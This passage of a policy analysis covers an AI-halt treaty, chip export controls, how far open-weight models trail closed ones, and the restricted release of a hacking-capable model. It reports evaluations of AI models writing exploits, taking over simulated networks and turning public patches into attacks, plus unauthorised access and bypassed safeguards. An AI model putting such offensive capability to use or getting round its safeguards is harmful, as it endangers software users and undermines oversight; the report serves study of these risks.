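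Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do great harm itself, substantially help to develop a model that would, or be modified to do either. Some existing models may already meet this broad definition, since AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. When Scher and colleagues drafted the treaty in 2025, they could allow existing models to keep running because those models didn't seem able to contribute much to AI research. A government adopting the treaty today would probably also need to limit what the models may work on.

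Because nobody knows where the point of no return is, Barnett recommends taking cheap steps now. Governments could count the chips in their territory, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, and start exchanging information with rivals. Most of these steps would be useful even to people who oppose a halt, since any rule about large training runs depends on knowing where the chips are.

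### Objections

Howard objects that restricting computers is too invasive. The treaty's threshold addresses this objection, since hardly any individual owns $500,000 worth of AI chips, but it does so only while it stays that high. Scher and colleagues say it might have to fall to eight chips, and Barnett concedes that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train D.

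Scher warns that, without safeguards, governments could also use the treaty's powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Officials would interview researchers, follow their employment and read their papers before publication. His list of measures includes sting operations and lie detectors, though he notes that scientists have not established that lie detectors work for screening.

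Scher and colleagues admit the danger but consider the alternative worse. They argue that if a private company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a strange argument for them to rely on, because they doubt anyone could make such a system obey. The risk of extinction gives them a better reason to accept the treaty's dangers, but it will persuade only people who think that risk is substantial.

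Secret state projects are a harder problem. Under the draft, a surprise inspection requires the consent of everyone on the Executive Council, so China and the United States could each block inspections at home, though a refusal would at least serve as a warning. Each would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites, which the treaty forbids the other to obstruct. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. But those inspectors were counting missiles and warheads, and a room of 100 chips is much easier to hide than a missile force.

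People would also give up some of AI's benefits under the treaty. They could keep using existing models, and officials could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. But DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed limit. Nobody could train another general-purpose model with that much computation without special permission, possibly for decades. Barnett expects this loss to look larger the longer governments wait, because more of the economy will depend on AI.

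Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty's drawbacks. They don't think society could adapt instead, because some AI-enabled weapons may be cheap to use and infeasible to defend against. Kapoor and Narayanan call catastrophic loss of control speculative, so they would not accept the 10% figure. The disagreement is mostly about what D is. The treaty may well be worth its drawbacks if D is a superintelligence that nobody can control. But it is both too broad and too narrow if D is a specialised model that helps to design viruses, because it would halt general-purpose AI while permitting small training runs and encouraging research on drug discovery.

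Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't have the political will for any of this, and suggest starting with measures to build trust. Yudkowsky, Soares, Scher and Barnett have all worked at the same institute, so their agreement isn't independent support.

### Chip controls with a different purpose

Governments already restrict chips, but mainly to stay ahead of each other. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. In May, American officials had confirmed that firms headquartered in China need a licence for such chips wherever they operate (Quartz, 2026). A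 spokesperson for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, said their purpose was to safeguard "critical American technology".

The November rule is a step towards what Barnett wants because it makes the owners of data centres answerable for who uses their chips. But it doesn't limit what American companies may train, and it doesn't restrict research. The same agency had relaxed its policy on sales to China in January, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against exporting Nvidia's H200 chip with case-by-case review. That change would make little sense if the aim were to halt AI.

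Such controls might even make a later halt harder. Sastry and colleagues report a worry that the controls push China to build its own chip industry faster, although others reply that China was already doing so. If the worry is right, a treaty would have to cover two supply chains, including a Chinese one that no longer depended on the other.

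## How long withheld AI capabilities have stayed ahead of public ones

The three camps need different amounts of time. Aschenbrenner wanted secrecy to give the leader one or two years. Toner wants an interval long enough for defenders to prepare. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In most measurements from 2026, the lag between a capability first appearing in a closed model and an open-weight model matching it was four to eight months. That is too short for Aschenbrenner's plan and gives defenders time for only the quicker preparations. But nearly all of these figures are for models that companies were already selling to the public, so a capability that a company kept entirely to itself might stay ahead for longer.

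### How to measure a lag

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a simple formula:

lag = *D* − *T*

Here *D* is the release date of an open-weight model, and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as well on the same tests. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and nobody can calculate the lag for that level until an open-weight model reaches it. Lags measured this way therefore leave out the capabilities that are hardest for open-weight models to match.

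The research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better.

The two methods can give different results for the same events. Suppose that closed model A comes out on 1 January, a clearly better closed model B on 1 April, and an open-weight model equal to A on 1 June. The formula gives five months, because A reached that level in January. Epoch's method gives two, because A was the best closed model until April. Epoch's figure then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. If none does by September, it also reaches five months.

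The estimated lag also depends on what counts as a match. Epoch resampled its test scores many times and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch had required a higher actual score, the average lag would have been six months instead of four. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The open-weight models were therefore more than four months behind if the lag is measured by how long the leading developers took to make that much progress.

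The measured lag also depends on the starting date and on how close a score must be to count as a match. According to Epoch's data, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, scored slightly higher when it came out on 27 January 2026, nine months after o3's release and thirteen after its announcement. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 had come within a point and a half of o3 in July 2025, so a looser rule would probably put the lag at only three months from release.

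For Toner's purposes, measurement should start when defenders first learn what a model can do, or can first use it. Measuring how long a secret lasted requires an earlier starting date, when the company first had the model working, but outsiders rarely know that date.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and o1

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, released smaller versions first, and published the full weights in November. Two master's students at Brown University had posted their own version in August, so OpenAI's lead over them was about six months.

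GPT-3 stayed ahead for much longer. OpenAI published a paper about it in May 2020 but let people use it only through its own servers. Meta released the weights of OPT-175B, a model of about the same size, 23 months later, and BigScience, an international project, released BLOOM after 25 months. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, OPT-175B 4.3 × 10²³ and BLOOM 3.7 × 10²³, so neither group saved computing power by coming second. The three models are matched by size because Epoch gives no score for any of them. OpenAI had described its method in the paper, so the followers probably lacked chips, engineers or interest more than ideas.

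The lag fell to four months with o1, measured from OpenAI's preview to the release of DeepSeek's open-weight R1. Measured from the full version of o1, released on 5 December 2024, it was less than seven weeks. Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. By a strict standard, R1 did not quite match o1, because even a revised version from May 2025 scored slightly below the full o1 in Epoch's index, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

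Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but the difference between GPT-3 and o1 fits the earlier argument about what makes redevelopment slow. In 2020 few organisations could have trained a model as large as GPT-3. By late 2024 several Chinese companies already had large models, and o1's advance was a further stage of training that they could add to those models.

### The measurements from 2026

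The most detailed study of a dangerous capability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. The study used two kinds of test to compare how well open and closed models hack.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of code does. Their difficulty ranged from the level of someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security to that of an expert with ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

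The second kind of test was a long attack on a simulated network. One such attack, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best even when it was released. AISI trusts these results less than those from the short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or just loses track of a long plan.

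AISI estimated an overall gap of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025. It thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open-weight models' capabilities because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking, which implies a lag of about four months, and equal to GPT-5.2 overall, which implies about six. In May, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

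CAISI's method comes from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit the results. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which came out a day earlier, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400) ≈ 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

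Two other estimates fall in the same range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, which used 291 hacking tasks and ten professional security experts. The best closed models succeeded half the time on tasks that took the experts about three hours, and that task length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were 5.7 months behind, or one doubling, so they could handle tasks about half as long. In October, Epoch AI put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking.

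| Measured by | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best available each day | General | 4 (6 on a stricter rule) |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, long attacks | Just under 7 |
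| Lyptus Research | Open models | Hacking | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

### Why the figures differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro's measured lag behind the closed models depends on the tests used. It was about two months in DeepSeek's own results, five months on AISI's short hacking tasks, and eight months on CAISI's full set of tests.

CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some of them were not public. DeepSeek's model nearly matched GPT-5.5 on familiar mathematics problems, scoring 97% against 100% on one set. It scored 46% against 79% on a partly secret set of abstract puzzles, and 44% against 78% on an unpublished test that CAISI built, which involved translating programs between programming languages. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising their scores on public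 ones. Epoch AI's own estimate of four months may therefore be too low.

Differences in score are even less reliable than lags. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence calculation from October 2026 that the best Chinese model was 3% behind the best American one on the LiveBench tests, down from 15% earlier in the year. Some weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the leading Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The best models have little room to pull ahead on a test they have nearly mastered, and Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

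The sources also disagree about whether the lag is growing. AISI found that it had shrunk for hacking, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier said the general lag had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. CAISI sees the Chinese models falling further behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI, as a US government body, probably has a political agenda, and notes that the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant gap. Epoch AI had measured an average lag of three months up to October 2025, close to its later estimate of four. None of these series is long enough to establish whether the lag is growing, and a single strong release can change any of the estimates by months.

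Open-weight models probably take about four months to match closed ones on short, well-defined tasks, and six to eight months on long tasks or on tests that their developers haven't seen. An attacker who wants an AI to break into a network unaided needs a model that can handle long or unfamiliar tasks. An attacker who can do the planning and needs help only with particular steps may manage with a model that can handle short, well-defined tasks.

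### What open-weight models had not yet matched

AISI's July estimate compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from February or earlier. In April, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those advances.

An early test came on 23 July, when Moonshot was about to release the weights of its new model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether the model could write exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a computer, for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The best American models scored 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The difference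 was greatest at the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The best American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 reached it on none.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times. Whether that counts as catching up depends on whether an attacker can tolerate nine failures. Nobody was watching for intruders on the simulated network, but on a real one the failed attempts could give the attacker away.

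The institutes did not estimate Kimi K3's lag in months, and they called their results preliminary. The results are compatible with AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag, since only about three months had passed since April. But they show why an average lag is a poor guide to the most dangerous abilities, which are usually the newest and hardest to match.

A model can also be dangerous while it is still behind the leading ones. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits for roughly $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Once open-weight models reach a given level of capability, they may also be much cheaper to run than closed ones. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full-length attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4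 Pro.

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two top-ranked models in the world in July, had failed every time. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that open-weight models lag by four to six months, so comparable open models would probably appear during 2027.

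A lag of four to six months from the announcement would end between April and June. The lag may be longer for an advance this large, but even nine months would end in September, so Haigh's forecast leaves plenty of room for error. The forecast is about what the models can do in a test, and this test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The network had no human defenders, AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

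### Whether the followers did it alone

A six-month lag could mean that outsiders need six months to work out independently what the leader knows, or that they need six months to copy it. The distinction matters for anyone who hopes to keep D within a limited group, because the leader can hinder copying but can do very little about independent redevelopment.

The leading American companies seem to reproduce each other's advances very quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day in February 2026 and scored within a point of each other on Epoch AI's index. The two advances that AISI recorded in April also came from these two companies. They hire each other's staff and can study each other's products, so their work isn't fully independent, but neither had time to copy the other's finished model. Chinese companies have fewer of the best chips and might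 lag by several months for that reason, even if they copied nothing.

American officials think Chinese developers copy American models. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of advanced American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had already accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model and of having access to Nvidia GB300 chips, which are subject to American export controls. Several of China's leading laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation. The officials have access to intelligence, but they also want to justify export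 controls, and neither accusation shows how much the copying helped.

Training compute offers some indirect evidence. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, after training that Epoch estimates took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August with perhaps 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eleven times as much, though Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. If better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold a year, half a year of progress explains a factor of 3^0.5 ≈ 1.7. Distillation could explain the remaining factor of six or seven, because a model learns faster from a stronger model's worked answers than from ordinary text. So could a more efficient design or training aimed at the tests. The makers of OPT-175B and BLOOM, who had no such shortcut, used more compute than OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

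The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly at hacking. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so a company that collected Claude's answers would get many about programming but very few about exploits. The American models in the Kimi K3 test had these blocks switched off, so they showed abilities that customers would rarely see.

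This is plausible, but other results don't fit it well. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on abstract puzzles and program translation, which no company blocks. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall, the opposite pattern from Kimi K3. The public evidence of distillation is most specific for the three laboratories that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude. Z.ai, whose model was the best open-weight one at hacking in June 2026, is not one of them, though it may have distilled another model or avoided detection.

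Distillation and access to American chips probably explain part of the catching up, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

### How far a leader can slow its followers

If followers depend on the leader, the leader can slow them down in several ways. It can find and close suspicious accounts. It can hide the model's reasoning, which is more useful for training than the final answer alone. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, however, and R1 still followed within months. The leader can also block particular subjects, as Anthropic does with hacking, or decline to sell the model at all, which leaves outsiders nothing to distill.

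The published lags may not apply to D if a company takes this last option. They come almost entirely from models that anyone could pay to use, and whose answers anyone could collect. Developers trying to catch up with a company that kept D in-house couldn't collect D's answers, and might not know that D was possible. How much longer they would take is hard to estimate, because companies rarely reveal when they first had a model working. Epoch AI notes that its figures may understate the true gap because they leave out models that the leading companies haven't released.

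In the autumn of 2026 American companies and officials tightened restrictions on both distillation and chips. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and the US government made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips in other Asian countries. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with closed models that hide their reasoning. Tom's Hardware writes that the lag of Chinese models, which Mozilla estimated in September at three to six months, could grow to nine. It doesn't explain the basis for this figure, and new American models came out in the same weeks, so a wider gap would not necessarily be due to the restrictions. If the figure is right, the restrictions would add three to six months.

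This approach has two limits. First, a follower can distill whichever strong model has the weakest protection. The Korea Times reports that by September OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and Anthropic all had models ahead of Kimi K3, so one careful company can't close this route without the others. Second, restrictions give followers a reason to become independent. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips made by China's Huawei. Robert Lea, the analyst behind Bloomberg Intelligence's figure, thinks Chinese researchers are getting better at running models well on the hardware they have, which could weaken the American controls.

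Scher and colleagues assume that if the leading American companies halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up and keep advancing. But a company that owed much of its speed to distilling American models would have no stronger model to learn from once it caught up, and would probably slow down. The halt would then buy more time than the measured lag suggests, provided that all the leading American companies took part.

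## What withholding Claude Mythos Preview achieved in 2026

A delay of several months helps only if people use it. The clearest test so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, because the model was so good at hacking, let only selected defenders use it. By the end of August, anyone could download a Chinese model that wrote exploits about as well. In between, defenders found more than 100,000 flaws and patched a small fraction of them. Some people had predicted a disaster if criminals got such a model. That has not clearly happened, but people disagree about why.

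### A model for selected defenders

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from its general skill at programming and reasoning. With almost no human guidance, it found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

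Anthropic expected other developers, some of them less careful, to have similar models soon. It gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It thought defending the world's software might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months.

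Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview after finishing it but announced that it existed, so rivals learned at once that such a model was possible. OpenAI was already close, and released GPT-5.5 the same month. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview.

A group of Discord users also got unauthorised access to Mythos during the early preview, according to the security vendor Propelex. That report is thin evidence, and using a model on Anthropic's servers is much less serious than stealing its weights, because Anthropic can cut off an intruder. But more than 50 organisations can use Mythos, so it has a great many users, and any of them might share a password.

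By the summer Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, and reserved a version without the hacking safeguards, Mythos 5, for vetted organisations. (The American government also issued an export-control order on Mythos 5 in June.) In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access. It tested another model, Claude Opus 5.5, at different levels of access on ten multi-stage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the lowest level of vetted access 4 attempts succeeded, and at the next level 34 did.

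### A rival that anyone could download

On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company had trained the model specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws and confirm that they are real, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was well behind at turning flaws into attacks, completing 130 tasks in a six-hour test against 247 for Mythos 5.

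The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to restricted access. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have these tools without depending on a few closed-model companies. But Z.ai thought the model dangerous enough to hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the delay as a temporary guardrail, in contrast to the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

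Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it could enforce that restriction only on its own servers. CAISI had already noted that people who run GLM-5.2's weights themselves can get around the safeguards.

GLM-5.3 also shows that a company can do little about precursors that are already public. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, with much more training added at the end. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, so even perfect security at Anthropic would not have stopped Z.ai, or another company with enough chips and skill, from trying to train it further.

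The weights came out a little under five months after Anthropic's announcement. That lag is within the usual range for models on public sale, so withholding Mythos Preview from customers doesn't seem to have slowed followers much. But outsiders could learn from other strong systems, such as GPT-5.5 and later models, so this isn't a clean test. Nobody has shown publicly how much, if anything, Z.ai learned from them.

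### How close GLM-5.3 came

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working exploits for flaws in Google Chrome, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic also used its own test of whether a model can take full control of a program. On 100 randomly chosen tasks from that test, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. Two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on none of them.

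These differences are too small to rank the models. In the first test the success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, or 12.9% for both models together. If every attempt were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(2 × 0.129 × 0.871 / 410) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

The 1.5-point difference could easily be chance, but the data are also compatible with Mythos Preview being about six points better. Several attempts at the same flaw aren't fully independent, so the true uncertainty is even larger. The second test has even fewer successes to compare.

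Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, also reports that in trials GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser component and in device drivers with help from Anthropic's researchers. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built a working exploit from flaws that were already public, taking 20 minutes of a person's attention and costing $20.40 in computing at Z.ai's prices.

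There are several reasons for caution. Anthropic ran all these tests in isolated environments, where no defender was trying to stop the attack. It also competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open weights are dangerous. GLM-5.3 may also have done well partly from memory. In separate tests, the security firm Irregular found that the model repeatedly reproduced memorised code, even when told not to. If its training data included fixes or exploits for well-known Chrome flaws, the first test would overstate its skill with new ones.

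CAISI's assessment of 17 September gives some reassurance that Anthropic wasn't exaggerating. The agency found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking, and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American models. Irregular's results suggest the gap was bigger for whole attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. GLM-5.3 had probably caught up with the Mythos Preview of April at writing exploits, but by then the defenders were using something better.

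### What defenders found and what they fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. By October, the total included at least 129,000 verified flaws that partners had found between April and July, and another 5,500 from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of these were of high or critical severity. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

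The number of fixes depends heavily on what one counts:

| What the count covers | Flaws | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by 22 May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Flaws found by the surveyed partners and by Anthropic's scans, as of October | About 134,500 | Over 9,300 patches | About 7% |
| Anthropic's public list of open-source flaws on 2 November, without duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 | 217 | 4% |
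| Everything Anthropic's open-source scans had flagged by 2 November | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

The figure of 9,300 patches comes from Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, which adds that only 33 organisations supplied data. The last two rows come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws. Garrity calls the record a "staggering failure" and points out that Anthropic's count of reported findings grew by nearly 12,000 between September and November, while the number marked as fixed grew by only 15.

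The lowest figure is too low, since nobody has checked most of those 37,966 findings. The list of fixes is also incomplete. Garrity has traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as Anthropic lists as fixed, and some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. But even by the highest figure, most of the known flaws remain unfixed.

The delay comes from the work people do on each flaw. Before reporting one, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces it, reassesses how serious it is, checks whether a fix exists and writes a report. Volunteers then design the patch, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but this presumably covers only flaws already patched, which would make the process look faster than it is. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed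 about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

That service lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, so the checking falls to people who were already overloaded. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says that of the first 34 he examined, 19 weren't security flaws and 6 were minor. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its checked findings are real. Curl is only one project, and an unusually well-tested one, but its results give reason to doubt that this rate applies to unchecked reports.

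Companies fixing their own code were much quicker. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. Some of the benefit therefore didn't require a withheld model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) likewise says that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without Mythos. The duplicates on Anthropic's list, which rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, may be further evidence. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. Attackers can also find the flaw during that wait.

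### Why a published fix is not yet protection

A patch protects users only once it reaches them, and publishing it can put them at greater risk in the meantime, because the change to the code shows an attentive reader where the flaw was. Security specialists call the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it the patch gap. Attackers have long known about this gap, but exploiting it took expertise and a lot of work.

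*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of whether GLM-5.3 could do that work. Epoch AI gave the model only what an attacker could have known when each version of Firefox came out. The model produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks let an attacker read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing to produce. The fastest took 12 hours, and the time limit was 48. No provider's safeguards intervened.

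The study doesn't show that a novice could do this for $1,000. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in all, part of it on building a realistic test environment. On the most recent versions, the model also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Similar attacks on Chrome failed despite about $100,000 of spending. Ament and colleagues don't say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

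Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week. A small calculation shows why this may not be enough. Suppose that developers publish fixes at random times, that each fix goes out with the next weekly update, and that all users install it at once. If an attacker needs *a* days to build an exploit and updates come every *g* days, the share of fixes that the attacker can exploit in time is

1 − *a* / *g*

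With weekly updates, an attacker who needs two days to turn a public fix into an exploit can do so before the next update for 5/7, or 71%, of fixes. One who needs 12 hours can do so for 93%. Daily updates would stop the slower attacker completely, but the faster one could still exploit half of the fixes. Users often install updates late, so the real success rates are higher. Keeping a fix private until the update is ready works better than either schedule, but this is awkward for open-source projects, which normally develop their code in public.

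The months before August were valuable because users who installed patches then closed flaws before any open-weight model could cheaply exploit them. Developers have yet to patch much of what Glasswing found, and when they publish those fixes, they will reveal the flaws to attackers who have GLM-5.3.

### Whether an open Mythos would have been a disaster

Anthropic believes Glasswing gave defenders a head start, which ended when GLM-5.3 was released. Fasano and colleagues regard the release of GLM-5.3 as a sudden, large gain for attackers, because the model can build complete exploits and simple techniques can often bypass its safeguards. They accept that defenders can use the model too.

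Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in early October. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He argued that an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have led to more attacks but left the world "more or less fine". He was answering predictions like podcast host Rob Wiblin's that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got the model.

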